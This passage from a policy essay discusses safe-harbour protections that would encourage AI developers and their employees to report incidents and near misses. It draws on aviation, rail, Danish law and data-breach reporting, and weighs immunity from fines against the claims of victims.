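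### Employees and companies need separate protection

An engineer who left a test connected to the internet fears for her job, while her employer fears lawsuits and regulators. The company can remove much of her fear without a new law by promising not to discipline honest mistakes, as British Airways did. It might also have to promise not to name her in a public report. California's SB 53 goes further for some safety staff by prohibiting developers from retaliating against them for reporting certain serious dangers.

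Protecting only the company could leave a developer who discloses a mistake worse off. If a lab received immunity for reporting that "an employee misconfigured the test", it could avoid a penalty and still dismiss the employee, and her colleagues would learn to keep quiet. A lab should therefore have to protect its staff before it qualifies for immunity.

Protecting only employees also has limits. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that people become less willing to report internally if the law requires their organisation to give their names to the government. Even an engineer who trusts her manager may hesitate if her account could be used in a lawsuit against the company. The law can reduce this problem by keeping employees' names and interviews confidential while leaving the company responsible for what happened.

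### Designs for a safe harbour

The most useful step may be to keep the learning record separate from enforcement, as American law does for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, and litigants suing for damages may use its factual records but not its accident reports. An AI law could likewise let courts use logs, test results and the sequence of events, but not the reviewers' culpability labels or their interviews with staff. Claimants would have to prove negligence themselves, and reviewers could write frankly without their findings deciding a lawsuit.

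Such a body would also need an independent recipient for reports. Wei and Heim note that reporters tend to trust agencies without enforcement powers, and that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. The recipient would need people who can analyse very long transcripts, and legal authority to keep them confidential. METR has relevant expertise and cannot fine anyone, but as a private organisation it cannot guarantee that a court will never demand its files. The railways' experience suggests that companies may not join even if the recipient is trustworthy.

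Almost every safe harbour has an exception for the worst conduct, because the public would not accept one that protected sabotage. Gross negligence is a common threshold, but a company cannot be sure in advance how others will apply the term, and trained raters often disagree about culpability. The Danish exclusions are easier to predict. An AI safe harbour could likewise exclude companies that destroyed logs, lied in a report, missed the deadline or let a failure recur after promising to fix it. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, Alaska Airlines similarly withholds protection from employees whose repeated errors show a general lack of care and from those who fail to report promptly.

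Exceptions can also become loopholes. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that some states had exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

A pilot of the kind GovAI recommends could show which protection works if governments introduced the protections one at a time, rather than all at once as Denmark did. For example, they could begin with confidentiality, add immunity from fines for near misses after a year, and culpability labels a year later. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success because labs run more agents every year. Auditors could instead search a random sample of each lab's logs for incidents and calculate what share of them the lab had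 already reported. Researchers have made similar estimates in aviation, where one study estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. The results would still be suggestive at best, because there are so few labs.

Other proposals use financial incentives. The think tank IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. It also recommends protecting them from liability for taking part. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an insurer, owned by the AI companies, that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would understand the technology and have a financial reason to prevent failures. But they would also be competitors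 looking at one another's secrets, and might be lenient about failures they had also had. Both schemes would still need a way to detect concealment.

The United States had no safe harbour for AI developers by mid-November. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, according to Constantin, members discussed national reporting standards for AI developers, and ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The second idea would protect potential victims of AI agents, but not the labs that built the agents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes the meeting as a discussion of possible approaches, with no new legal protection adopted. An existing law that limits liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and companies will be reluctant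 to build a reporting programme around protection that could lapse.

### Whether immunity would harm victims

The main objection to safe harbours is that they could protect wealthy companies from legal claims by the people they harm. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (September 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies warn of catastrophe while asking for exemptions from antitrust and state law. Neither Bessent nor Teachout was discussing incident reports in particular, but a safe harbour could easily become another such exemption.

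Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who could take them to court, reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. A safe harbour that removed too much of the threat of legal action might increase both reporting and the number of failures.

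Supporters can reply that victims gain nothing from liability for an incident they never hear about. If companies conceal incidents and the chance of discovery is 0.2, victims will be unable to sue in four out of five such cases. A safe harbour that removes fines but lets victims claim damages could help them. However, it would give companies limited relief, because damages may be most of the cost of disclosing a serious incident. In the model, removing a fine of 1 from a total cost of 10 would not persuade the company to disclose.

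Safe harbours therefore suit near misses best, because nobody has been hurt and the company's main worry may be fines or bad publicity. NASA's system and the Danish law likewise exclude accidents. For incidents that cause serious harm, a duty to report, backed by inspections and heavier penalties for concealment, works better because it raises p and C without taking anything from victims.

Some incidents fall in between, such as a break-in that exposes a stranger's data but causes no obvious loss. A company that reports one could be protected from fines, provided it also tells the people affected what happened and keeps the evidence they would need to make a claim.
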